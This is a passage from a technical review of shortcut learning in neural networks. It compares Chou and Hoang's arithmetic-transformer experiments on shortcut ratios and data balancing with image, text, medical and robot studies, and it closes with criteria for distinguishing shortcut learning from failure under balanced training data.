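| Measurement | One layer, one head, r = 0.9 | Two layers, two heads, r = 0.5 | Two layers, two heads, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Final cosine similarity | −0.98 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Final gradient ratio | 8.8 | 0.99 | 16.8 |
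| Highest size ranking | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Final size ranking | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Parity encoding when size ranking was highest | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Parity encoding at success, or at the end of training if there was none | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Final attention to the largest integer | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The two failures look very different. The trapped networks put nearly all their attention on the largest integer and kept it there. The balanced networks did not fall back on the shortcut that Chou and Hoang had neutralised. They never developed a strong preference for larger integers, and by the end they put only 8% of their attention on the largest one, less than the 14% it would receive if they spread attention evenly over the five integers and the start and end markers.

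At r = 0.9, the successful two-layer networks first developed a shortcut circuit as strong as that of the trapped networks, then moved their attention away from the largest integer. At the end of training, that integer received 22% of the attention in successful runs and 62% in unsuccessful ones. A similar split appeared at r = 0.7 (14% and 57%) but not on balanced data, where there was no shortcut circuit to replace. These attention figures come from one fixed sequence per test set, so they don't show how much attention varies across inputs.

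Parity encoding is a less specific sign of success, because using the shortcut also requires a network to distinguish odd from even. This explains why the trapped networks encoded parity fairly well without learning to add it up across the sequence. The balanced networks encoded it poorly.

When the first integer was the shortcut, the corresponding measure was attention to the first position. In the two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, this attention peaked at 67% and had fallen to 31% by the time they succeeded. One-layer, one-head networks showed no such peak. Chou and Hoang suggest that these networks implement the shortcut without concentrating attention on one position.

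They also tested each head directly by setting its output to zero, or by copying its activity from a run on one kind of example into a run on the other. They call a head *robust* if removing it lowers accuracy on both kinds of example and copying it helps in both directions. When the two-layer networks at r = 0.9 succeeded, at least 96% of their heads were robust. But all 30 of the two-head networks formed at least one clearly robust head at some point, including the seven that never succeeded.

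More surprisingly, so had 23 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks trained on balanced data. This fits badly with Chou and Hoang's statement that the conditions for reorganising the circuit do not arise on balanced data. Some of these networks may have learned part of the core rule, or a rule that works on some of the inputs, without reaching 100%. Chou and Hoang don't report the networks' accuracy on conflicting examples or on the training data, so their results don't show how close they came to success or whether they memorised the training examples instead.

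### Shortcut saturation

Chou and Hoang explain the benefit of imbalance by *shortcut saturation*. A network trained at r = 0.9 quickly learns the shortcut and becomes confident on the examples where it agrees with the label, so their gradients shrink. The network still misclassifies the conflicting examples, whose gradients stay large and make up a growing share of the training signal. If the network has enough capacity, this signal reorganises the attention heads until they compute the core rule. On balanced data, the shortcut is right half the time, so the network never becomes confident in it and neither group of examples dominates the training signal.

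In this account, a one-layer network fails at high r because the shortcut and the core rule compete for the same parameters. A two-layer network can keep the shortcut in one layer while it learns the core rule in the other. The measurements only partly support this division, since almost every head in both layers was robust when the network succeeded.

The gradient ratios seem to support saturation, but they need careful interpretation. In the calculation by Qiu and colleagues, once a network has learned the shortcut and nothing else, an agreeing example has influence 1 − r and a conflicting one has influence r. The gradient ratio should therefore be

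r/(1 − r),

which is 1 at r = 0.5, 2.33 at r = 0.7 and 9 at r = 0.9. The one-layer, one-head networks had ratios of 1.00, 2.37 and 8.84, which match this prediction closely.

But at a ratio of 9, conflicting examples only balance the agreeing ones, if the test examples are representative. Chou and Hoang measured both gradients on test sets of equal size, while the training data at r = 0.9 contain nine agreeing examples for every conflicting one. In the trapped networks, the two groups' gradients also point in nearly opposite directions, so they cancel and training stalls. The average ratio of 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head networks exceeds this break-even point. However, it varies widely between seeds (standard deviation 12.7) and comes from the end of training, after most of the networks had succeeded, so it may be a consequence of success. Chou and Hoang suggest that the reorganisation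 of the circuit raises the ratio above 9.

The conflicting examples also gain a larger share of the signal, but their total weight is smaller. By the same calculation, it is 0.09 once a network has learned the shortcut at r = 0.9, compared with 0.25 at the start of training on balanced data. Any effect of saturation therefore has to come from the relative strength of the two groups. This is plausible with AdamW, which partly compensates for smaller gradients, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

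The three-class results are harder to explain by saturation. At r = 0.50, a network that relies on the shortcut alone should give its answer a probability of only 50%. Its loss on agreeing examples would then be 0.69, well above zero, compared with 1.10 for guessing among three classes. Yet two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 27 of 30 runs with the first integer as the shortcut. A modest imbalance in the gradients may be enough for success, in which case near-zero loss is not required. The gradient measurements cover only the largest-integer parity task, so they don't show whether a modest imbalance is enough in the three-class task.

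Opposition between the two gradients doesn't explain the failure on balanced data either. Chou and Hoang write in their introduction that the gradients remain opposed on balanced data, but in their measurements the opposition disappeared in 28 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks, none of which succeeded. In their discussion, they accordingly attribute the failure to the lack of amplification. In the settings they compare that had both successful and unsuccessful runs, the successful runs did end with less opposition, for example 0.10 against −0.65 for two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9. Less opposition may therefore accompany success without being enough to produce it.

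All of this evidence is correlational. Chou and Hoang did not, for instance, force a network to move its attention away from the largest integer and check whether it then learned the core rule. Removing some heads did affect accuracy, but this shows what a head contributes to a trained network, not why training produced it. They describe the pathway as consistent with their results and leave causal interventions to future work. The success counts are much firmer than the explanation, because the experiment varied r directly and held the architecture and training set size fixed.

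### Success that disappears

The lenient success criterion matters most at the higher weight decay. At r = 0.9, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100% on the conflicting examples, but 15 of them later fell back to near-complete reliance on the shortcut, leaving six that kept the core rule. On balanced data, only one of the 30 networks ever reached 100%. If we count only lasting success, six networks succeeded at r = 0.9 and at most one did on balanced data. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

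Some networks also relapsed at the lower weight decay. In the two-layer networks at r = 0.9, almost all heads were robust at the moment of success, but only about two thirds of all heads were robust at the end of training. The second figure also includes heads from runs that never succeeded. The figure of 23 out of 30 therefore counts every network that found the core rule, including any that no longer used it after 15,000 epochs.

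Chou and Hoang call these relapses "slingshot" regressions. The term comes from *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), in which Thilak, Littwin and colleagues found that networks trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam can alternate between stable and unstable periods late in training. In each cycle, the weights of the last layer grow rapidly, the training loss spikes, and the size of the weights then levels off. Chou and Hoang don't report the size of these weights or any spikes in the training loss, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the relapses have the same cause.

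Thilak and colleagues linked slingshots to grokking, in which networks generalise late, whereas these networks stopped generalising. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes both the cause of slingshots and the reason they can lead to generalisation as unclear. Until someone explains the relapses, it is uncertain whether imbalance makes the core rule stable or only easier to find.

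### When balanced training works

The same networks can succeed on balanced data with the same rule. When Chou and Hoang drew the integers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in all ten runs at every ratio. With one head per layer, they succeeded in 7, 9 and 10 of ten runs as r increased from 0.5 to 0.9. At the higher weight decay, the two-head networks succeeded in all ten runs on balanced data and in eight at each of the other ratios, but ten seeds are too few to establish a difference of that size.

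Chou and Hoang attribute the change to an easier task, because the network has fewer symbols to sort into odd and even. But the narrower range also leaves only 161,051 possible sequences, so if the training set still contained 16,384 examples, it covered up to 10% of them instead of 0.5%. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the balanced networks needed a simpler rule or more complete data.

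A third change is probably too small to matter. The range from 0 to 10 contains six even integers and five odd ones, so the bits are no longer exactly uniform. Their mean is 1/11, which gives each integer's parity a correlation of about 0.00007 with the label. In a sample of 16,384 examples, chance produces correlations of around 0.008.

The one-layer, one-head network still failed more often at high imbalance on the easier task. It succeeded in five of ten runs on balanced data, eight at r = 0.7 and one at r = 0.9. The shortcut can therefore prevent a network from learning a task that it is able to learn, and balancing the data can help that network even if a deeper one doesn't need it.

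### Why earlier experiments found the opposite

Qiu and colleagues also combined a parity rule with a simpler shortcut, and their comparison included balanced data. They counted the epochs a network needed before its answers reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, which was the parity rule. Strong shortcuts increased that number. In their experiments, removing the shortcut's correlation with the label helped the network learn the parity rule faster.

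The two studies differ in almost every detail of training. Qiu and colleagues trained feedforward networks with plain stochastic gradient descent on new examples at every step, while Chou and Hoang trained transformers with AdamW on a fixed training set. The shortcut and the core rule share their inputs only in Chou and Hoang's tasks. The studies also measured different outcomes, learning time in one and success within a fixed budget in the other, although a rule that takes too long to learn will count as a failure under a fixed budget.

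The optimiser is one possible explanation for the difference. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent in three-layer networks trained on the staircase version of Qiu and colleagues' data. Networks trained with Adam had higher test accuracy, and they represented the core feature better and the shortcut more weakly. This could help explain why networks trained with AdamW escaped from the shortcut so often, but it doesn't explain why they failed when there was no shortcut.

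LaBonte and Muthukumar agree with Chou and Hoang that saturation reduces the gradients from agreeing examples, but they reach the opposite conclusion about its effect on the core feature. In their analysis of XOR, large margins on agreeing examples suppress the core feature's growth. They expect balancing to help, and their theory predicts that it slows the initial learning of the shortcut. In Chou and Hoang's account, by contrast, a network that never learns the shortcut loses the amplification that would have led it to the core rule.

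The finished networks also differ. Qiu and colleagues and LaBonte and Muthukumar both found that the shortcut remained in separate units after the network had learned the core rule. In Chou and Hoang's networks, nearly every attention head contributed to both kinds of example when the network first succeeded. Attention heads and individual units are not directly comparable, but this overlap may be a sign that a circuit for the shortcut can turn into one for the core rule when both require the same information.

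### What the result implies for balancing methods

Chou and Hoang did not test any balancing method, though they present their finding as a warning against balancing data as a general remedy. Discarding agreeing examples from their training set at r = 0.9 until the groups were equal would leave about 3,280 examples. Their balanced training set had 16,384, so their experiment removes the imbalance without the data loss that this method usually causes. Weighting the examples would keep all of the data but would leave only about 1,640 distinct conflicting examples, a fifth as many as their balanced set had.

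They also did not test group distributionally robust optimisation, a method that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. A comparison at a fixed ratio can't predict the outcome of this method, because it can change the groups' weights during training, and a network might learn the shortcut before the method gives more weight to the conflicting examples.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The evidence for harm from balanced data comes from small transformers trained on arithmetic with five integers. The same networks learned from balanced data when the range of integers was smaller.

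## What happens when image, text and medical datasets are balanced?

On photographs, medical scans and text, balancing the data usually makes networks more accurate on conflicting examples. Chou and Hoang found the opposite for arithmetic. But few of the image, text and medical studies compare balanced and imbalanced training sets of the same size, and some of the "balanced" sets are far from the null ratio. Many networks still do poorly on some group after balancing, and it is hard to find out why.

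### Medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, studied three tasks, each with a known shortcut. In the first, a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was stroke thickness. In the second, it had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In the third, it had to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, and the shortcut was a filter that Müller and Berens had applied to some of the images.

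Each training set was roughly balanced between the two labels and between the two shortcut values, but label and shortcut were strongly correlated (r = 0.95). Müller and Berens rebalanced the data by sampling images with rare combinations of label and shortcut more often.

They also tried *disentanglement*. The network splits its internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and another for the shortcut, and the training loss penalises statistical dependence between the two. The version in the table measures this dependence with distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent.

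The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 50%. The shortcut is uninformative in the balanced test, and 95% of the images conflict with it in the inverted test.

| Training | Digits, balanced | Digits, inverted | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Eye scans, balanced | Eye scans, inverted |
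|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 88% | 79% | 46% | 92% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 97% | 88% | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| Disentanglement | 96% | 92% | 79% | 49% | 95% | 88% |
| Both | 98% | 98% | 88% | 85% | 99% | 98% |

A network that ignores the shortcut should do equally well on both tests. With standard training, the gap on X-rays was 33 points, and the network ranked the inverted cases worse than chance. Rebalancing reduced the gap to 4 points. On eye scans, a gap of 6 points remained, but the result on inverted cases varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points. These networks started from random weights, so the effect of rebalancing didn't depend on pretraining.

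The shortcut remained in the representation after rebalancing. When Müller and Berens applied a simple classifier to the part meant for the diagnosis, it identified the shortcut in 84% of the digits, 67% of the X-rays and 80% of the eye scans. For digits, this was slightly more than after standard training (80%), even though the gap between the two tests had disappeared. A network can therefore represent a shortcut without relying on it. Combining rebalancing with disentanglement lowered all three figures to 52–55%, close to chance.

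Müller and Berens then varied r in the training data and measured how much each method improved on standard training in the inverted test. On digits, no method helped much up to r = 0.85. Most gained 5 to 10 points at 0.95, and the best gained 25 to 30 at 0.98. On eye scans, the gains began at around 0.90 and reached 40 to 50 points at 0.98.

On X-rays, several methods already helped when r was between 0.70 and 0.85. Sex was the hardest of the three shortcuts to predict, but fluid around the lungs was also the hardest of the three labels. This fits the idea that a shortcut's influence depends on how available it is compared with the core feature, so no single value of r marks the point where shortcut learning begins.

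### Subsets with more conflicting examples

Dharmasiri and colleagues trained networks on small parts of ten datasets. In one comparison, they used either a random 40% of the data or a "group-balanced" 40%, which contains equal numbers of examples from each group as far as the data allow. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Random 40% | Group-balanced 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
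| UrbanCars-A | Background and nearby object | 16.8% | 50.4% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 58.2% | 83.3% |
| Coloured MNIST | Colour | 62.0% | 84.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | Background | 44.8% | 64.0% |
| CelebA | Gender | 58.9% | 71.1% |
| UrbanCars-C | Nearby object | 52.0% | 61.6% |
| MetaShift | Background | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 60.5% | 57.6% |
| NICO | Background | 44.0% | 40.0% |
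| CivilComments | Mentions of demographic groups | 77.4% | 72.0% |

Group-balancing helped on seven datasets, often by a lot, and accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on the other three. But many of the subsets were not at the null ratio, because Dharmasiri and colleagues didn't repeat any examples. If only 5% of a dataset conflicts with the shortcut, conflicting examples can make up at most 12.5% of a subset containing 40% of the data.

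In Waterbirds, the group-balanced subset can therefore contain at most 240 conflicting pictures out of 1,918, compared with about 96 in a random subset. The 25-point gain came when r fell from 0.95 to about 0.87, not to 0.5. The number of conflicting pictures also rose about two and a half times, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having more conflicting examples.

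The choice of examples in the subset also matters. Dharmasiri and colleagues also tested keeping the number from each group fixed but choosing the most difficult examples, judged by the errors of a model trained on the full data. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, worst-group accuracy was no higher than with random choices from each group. The most difficult examples may include mislabelled or very unusual images.

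### Robots and camera angles

In robot training data, balance can mean that the camera angle is independent of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* reports an experiment with a real robotic arm and π0, a pretrained model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The experimenters trained π0 further on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. When they paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other, the model succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the task filmed from that angle in training.

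Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised the success rate to 75% and stopped the model from following the camera angle. Generating artificial images of each task from the other angle raised the success rate to 55%.

After the third object was added, each of the original two tasks still appeared from only one angle, so angle and task were not independent and the angle still distinguished those two tasks perfectly. In the extra demonstrations, the angle did not indicate the task, and these examples were enough to change the model's behaviour on the original two tasks.

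More variety can also make the problem worse. In simulation, the experimenters increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but assigned a different angle to each task. A smaller model's success rate on new combinations fell to zero because every angle now identified a task.

Other simulations show that a model can stop using a shortcut and still fail at its task. As the experimenters made the training data more varied, the models first stopped following the camera angle and only later began to succeed. In between, a low success rate was no longer evidence that the models relied on the angle.

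### Balancing classes and balancing groups

The case for simple balancing goes back to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which compared balancing with more complicated methods on four datasets. In one of them, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word in the second sentence.

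One method cuts every group to the size of the smallest. The table shows how much data this leaves, calculated from the reported group counts, and how it affects worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Training examples | Examples kept | Share kept | Standard training | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 162,770 | 5,548 | 3.4% | 79.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 224 | 4.7% | 85.5% | 89.1% |
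| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 9,126 | 4.4% | 67.6% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 50,924 | 18.9% | 61.3% | 71.8% |

These training sets are at the null ratio, and networks trained on them did better than networks trained on all the data, even though Idrissi and colleagues had discarded most of it. On Waterbirds, 224 pictures were enough to reach 89.1%. But the networks had already been trained on large collections of photographs or text, so they probably had features for recognising birds beforehand. The experiment shows that balanced data can teach such a network which features to use, whereas Chou and Hoang's transformers also had to learn the features.

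Drawing examples from small groups more often, which keeps all the data, gave similar results (84.3%, 87.6%, 69.6% and 72.0%, in the order of the table). This method depended much more on regularisation than discarding data did. When Idrissi and colleagues chose only among networks with low weight decay and no early stopping, its average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points, compared with 1.5 points for discarding data. This agrees with the theory that weighting leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged.

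MultiNLI was the exception. Balancing added at most 2 points, while group distributionally robust optimisation reached 78.0%. Only 7% of the second sentences contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut is useless for most of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that removing the shortcut helped slightly, but that losing data cancelled out the benefit. They think that sampling small groups often does similar harm when training stops early, because the network then sees only part of the large groups.

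Idrissi and colleagues balanced classes by cutting each one to the size of the smallest. Worst-group accuracy fell to 51.2% on CivilComments and 82.4% on Waterbirds. It also fell from 67.6% to 64.9% on MultiNLI, where the classes were already almost equal and the method removed only about 300 of the 206,175 examples. The MultiNLI drop is almost certainly noise, so the 3-point drop on Waterbirds could be noise too.

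*The Group Robustness is in the Details* gives a reason to expect a real loss on Waterbirds, though. Landbirds are the larger class there, and class-balancing cuts them to the number of waterbirds, which reduces the landbirds in front of water from 184 to about 56. The shortcut stays as predictive as before, with r at 0.95, but the total number of pictures that contradict it falls from 240 to about 112.

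In CelebA, the larger class is people without blond hair, and it contains similar numbers of men and women. Removing images from this class to balance the classes keeps all the pictures of blond men, the smallest group, and increases their share of the data. Worst-group accuracy rose in this case.

The same study also found that when the experimenters sampled the smaller class more often or gave its examples more weight, instead of discarding data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments first improved and then collapsed as training went on. They believe the networks overfitted to the smallest group, whose few examples appeared repeatedly.

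A compromise did better on two of the three datasets. It discards part of the larger class, then samples the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. Worst-group accuracy reached 81.1% on Waterbirds, where discarding left a class ratio of 2:1, and 77.6% on CivilComments, where it left a ratio of 3:1.

These experiments show how a method called balancing can lead a model to memorise conflicting examples and still rely on the shortcut. They all balanced classes, so they don't show that training at the null ratio is harmful.

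Later work supports the importance of group balance. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that trains a network normally, then replaces its last layer and trains only that layer on data the network hasn't seen. Earlier studies had found that this improved worst-group accuracy even when the new data were imbalanced. Hill and colleagues at first suspected that the improvement came from how the network arranges the training examples internally, but their measurements didn't support this.

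Their experiments suggested that the improvement came from group balance instead. Retraining the last layer didn't help when the new data had the same group balance as the original training set, but it helped a lot when the groups were more equal. Two methods that didn't explicitly balance groups turned out to do so indirectly.

This approach works only if the network has learned the core feature in the first stage but gives it too little weight in the last layer. The features therefore come from imbalanced data, and the balanced data only change how the network combines them. Its success doesn't show that the network could have learned the same features from balanced data alone.

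### Shortcuts that nobody has measured

Networks can remain biased even when a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women for every label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using photographs labelled with objects or actions. They tested how accurately a second classifier could infer a person's gender from the labels a network predicted, and how accurately it could do so from the true labels. Gender was easier to infer from the predicted labels, and the difference was as large on the balanced data as on the original data.

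One possible explanation is that the networks used other features correlated with gender. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but children appear more often in the pictures of women. A network could then learn to associate children with cooking, although nobody had labelled the children. Even if each labelled object appears equally often with men and women, some combinations of objects may be more common with one gender.

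Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with text in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained BERT to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and if-then rules. BERT answered almost all new problems correctly when they came from the training distribution, but did much worse on problems generated in another way. Zhang and colleagues also constructed parameters for BERT that solve the problems, which shows that the network can represent the solution.

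One cue was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more often true in problems with many rules. Zhang and colleagues balanced true and false answers for each number of rules, which improved generalisation but didn't fully fix it. They concluded that removing all such cues together is infeasible, because the cues follow from the logic itself and have too many combinations to balance.

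*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, an image dataset with two controlled shortcuts, which makes the problem of several shortcuts easier to study. In its pictures of city and country cars, the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these shortcuts often increased reliance on the other.

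Gradient starvation offers an explanation. Once the background no longer predicts the label, the pictures that a network could classify by background strongly influence training again. The nearby object is then the easiest feature that still predicts their labels. If that object matches the label 95% of the time, a network can get 95% of new pictures right without recognising the car, even though the data are perfectly balanced for background.

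A test that varies only the background would miss this. Accuracy would be the same for both backgrounds, and an experimenter who did not know about the nearby objects would conclude that the network had learned to recognise cars. If accuracy then fell on pictures from elsewhere, the experimenter might call this a generalisation failure without a shortcut.

Medical data carry the same risk. Müller and Berens describe a set of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which almost all positive cases came from one source, while the negative cases came from other hospitals and periods. Networks could tell the sources apart by markers, annotations or image borders. Balancing the data for one of these features would have left the others in place.

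If a model still fails after natural data is balanced, the measured shortcut doesn't account for the whole failure, but an unmeasured one might. The failure is therefore weak evidence of a separate phenomenon. Unmeasured shortcuts are easier to rule out in arithmetic tasks, because the experimenter generates every input and can calculate which features predict the label, at least before taking a finite sample.

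### Whether full balance is possible or desirable

Balancing more features quickly uses up the data. Suppose two shortcuts each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other. Among 4,000 pictures of one class, only ten conflict with both. Cutting all eight combinations of class and shortcut features to that size would leave 80 pictures out of 8,000. With a third shortcut of the same kind, fewer than one picture per class, on average, would conflict with all three.

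Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words in a text dataset is not enough, because networks can exploit combinations of words. They also argue that balancing ever larger combinations would eventually remove information a network needs. In film reviews, for example, "good" and "not" might each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, while "not good" appears mostly in negative ones. That correlation comes from the meaning of the phrase, so a network should learn it.

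Balancing taken to its limit produces a parity task. Suppose an input has k two-valued features, all combinations of their values are equally common, and the label follows a fixed rule. If every subset that leaves out at least one feature is uninformative about the label, the rule must be the parity of all k features or its opposite. This is because any rule on these features is a weighted sum of their products, and balancing sets the weight of every product except that of all k features to zero. Complete balance would therefore remove every partial clue that gradient descent could use to learn the rule.

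Removing one shortcut that is known to be harmful doesn't require balancing data to that extent, and nobody proposes doing so. The results of Idrissi and colleagues are good evidence against the more general pessimism when the shortcut is known and enough examples conflict with it, but they don't resolve the objection about unknown shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models richer context, allowing them to decline to answer, and relying less on large task-specific datasets for training.

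Another reply is that the balance doesn't have to be exact. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analysed a linear classifier with one core feature and one shortcut, both noisy and equally easy to separate. They calculated its average accuracy over the four groups for 117,649 mixtures of those groups in the training data. Equal groups gave 92.1%, and about a tenth of all mixtures gave at least 91.8%.

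Solving their equations for equally frequent classes shows that a mild imbalance reduces accuracy only slightly. At r = 0.6, average accuracy is 92.0% and accuracy on conflicting examples is about 91%. At r = 0.95, these figures fall to about 84% and 71%. Collecting enough conflicting examples to lower r from 0.95 to 0.6 would therefore bring most of the benefit of lowering it to 0.5.

Pan and colleagues also derive which group to enlarge first. For many initial group sizes, the change that raises average accuracy fastest doesn't move directly towards equal groups. This could matter when new examples are expensive to collect, as with rare diseases.

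Their theory can't explain a failure on balanced training data, because it assumes that training finds the most accurate linear classifier for the training distribution. Training on equal groups is then optimal by definition for a test with equal groups. But in their experiments with variants of Waterbirds, some imbalanced training sets gave higher test accuracy than the balanced one.

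## By which criteria can the two failures be told apart?

No publication seems to list criteria for telling shortcut learning from generalisation failure under balanced training data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* organises research by where shortcuts come from and how people detect and mitigate them. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) comes closest to such a list. It distinguishes between training that gives the shortcut some weight, a model that follows the shortcut, and a failure on new data.

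Li analyses a linear classifier with two inputs, a core feature and a shortcut, each with the value +1 or −1. If the core feature is always right, training at any r between 0.5 and 1 gives the shortcut some weight, but the core feature keeps the larger weight, so the classifier makes no errors on any test data. If the core feature is noisy, the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the shortcut is right more often than the core feature in training.

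Following the shortcut does not always reduce accuracy. In one of Li's simulations, the core feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training. A classifier that follows the shortcut gets 85% of one test set right, better than the core feature would, but only 35% of another test set where the shortcut is usually wrong.

This model has only four possible inputs, which leaves nothing to memorise, and Li doesn't cover balanced data. The table below therefore lists criteria from several studies. Most of these studies used their criterion for another purpose, so some of the predictions about failure under balanced data are inferences.

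| Criterion | Shortcut learning | Failure under balance | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an unintended feature predict the label in training? | Yes | No | *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* |
| Does the model pass the in-distribution test? | Yes, or nearly | No | Geirhos and colleagues |
| How accurate is it on new conflicting examples? | Below chance | Near chance | Chou and Hoang |
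| What does the network represent? | The shortcut | Neither feature fully | Chou and Hoang |
| How do the gradients from the two groups develop? | Those from agreeing examples shrink and those from conflicting examples stay large | They stay similar in size | Chou and Hoang |
| Which remedy works? | Balancing the data | An easier rule, more data, longer training or a partial clue | Idrissi and colleagues; Paren; Chou and Hoang |

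### What the data and the test scores reveal

Counting training examples is enough to tell whether a known feature predicts the label. But a predictive shortcut doesn't guarantee a failure, as Li's classifier with a perfect core feature shows. And even when the counted features don't predict the label, a network may rely on a shortcut that nobody has counted, such as the nearby objects in UrbanCars.

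The in-distribution test has no natural pass mark. At r = 0.7, Chou and Hoang's trapped one-layer networks would score only about 70% on new data of the same kind. Many people would call that a failure and might conclude that the networks had learned no rule. Comparing the score with r is more informative, except on balanced data, where a network would score 50% whether it followed the shortcut or guessed.

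Accuracy below chance on conflicting examples is usually good evidence of a shortcut, because a network that guesses should be wrong only about half the time. But accuracy can also fall below chance without a shortcut. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) describes a case from modular division, where the task is to divide one number by another and give the answer as a remainder. Early in training, the network learned that zero divided by anything is zero, and its accuracy on all the other test questions then fell below chance.

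Davies and colleagues attribute this to how the training and test questions split the possible answers. For any dividend other than zero, each answer is correct for exactly one divisor. So an answer that the network saw with a particular dividend in training is wrong for every test question with that dividend. A network that favours the answers it has seen with a dividend will do worse than one that guesses.

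A gap in accuracy between agreeing and conflicting examples is therefore stronger evidence of shortcut learning than a low score alone. It also reveals partial reliance on a shortcut. A network that gets 97% of agreeing examples and 55% of conflicting ones right is above chance on both, but the shortcut still affects many of its answers.

### What the network has learned

A network can represent a shortcut without relying on it much, as Müller and Berens found with rebalanced medical images. Signs of the core rule can be equally misleading, since Chou and Hoang found robust attention heads in balanced networks that did not succeed. At r = 0.9, nine of the 30 one-layer, two-head networks also formed a robust head, but only one succeeded.

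Removing part of the network is more informative than looking for a feature in it. When Chou and Hoang set the attention output to zero in trapped one-layer networks at r = 0.9, accuracy on conflicting examples rose by 42 percentage points on average, from close to zero to just below chance. One would expect this if attention carried the shortcut and the network had no other rule to use. In the successful two-layer networks, the same change lowered accuracy by 28 points on average, though the effect varied widely between seeds.

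*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) takes another approach and measures the effective dimension of each class, which is roughly the number of directions in which the representations of its examples vary. A low dimension suggests that the network relies on few features, which fits shortcut learning. The measure may not carry over to failure under balance. Untrained networks have a very high dimension and also generalise poorly, so a high dimension might indicate this failure, but the study compares only networks with similar in-distribution accuracy. A network that fails on balanced data differs from a successful one in its in-distribution accuracy.

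Gradients measured on the training set may not reveal a shortcut once the network has memorised the examples that conflict with it. In the simulation by Puli and colleagues, the training loss approaches zero on both agreeing and conflicting examples after a long run, so both groups' gradients vanish, but the conflicting group still has the larger loss on new examples. Chou and Hoang avoided this problem by computing gradients on test examples. Even then, a gradient ratio near 1 is weak evidence of failure under balance, since r/(1 − r) equals 1 on balanced data even for a network that has learned only the shortcut.

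Chou and Hoang also measured the *sharpness* of the loss, or how steeply it rises when the parameters change slightly. In the two-layer, two-head networks, average sharpness at the end of training was 95 on balanced data and 39 at r = 0.9. The one-layer, two-head networks also failed in most runs on balanced data, but their average sharpness was only 25. Sharpness therefore can't serve as a seventh criterion.

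### What a successful remedy reveals

If balancing the data fixes a failure, the shortcut was probably part of the cause. But other remedies can fix the same failure. Puli and colleagues fixed their linear model by changing the loss while leaving r at 0.9, so anyone who expected only balancing to cure shortcut learning would misclassify this case. When they added a penalty on large weights instead, the same kind of model still relied on the shortcut.

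Balancing can also fail to fix a problem that a shortcut helped to cause. At the higher weight decay, Chou and Hoang's one-layer, one-head networks failed in every run at every ratio. At r = 0.9, the shortcut and the strong weight decay may both have been obstacles. Removing only the shortcut would then leave the success rate at zero, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had played no part.

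The remedies for failure under balanced training data are even less specific. Chou and Hoang's narrower range of integers made the rule easier, but it probably also made the training data more complete, so we can't tell from its success whether the original problem was a failure of search or too small a sample.

### Three cases

The next table shows how the criteria apply to two of Chou and Hoang's transformers and to the linear model of Puli and colleagues. Both transformers were trained with the lower weight decay on the task in which the parity of the largest integer is the shortcut.

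| Criterion | One-layer, one-head transformer, r = 0.9 | Two-layer, two-head transformer, r = 0.5 | Linear model, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive unintended feature | Yes | No | Yes |
| In-distribution accuracy | About 90% | Not reported | About 84% |
| Accuracy on new conflicting examples | Near 0% | Not reported, but below 100% in every run | About 30% |
| Representation | Shortcut | Neither feature fully | Shortcut and noise |
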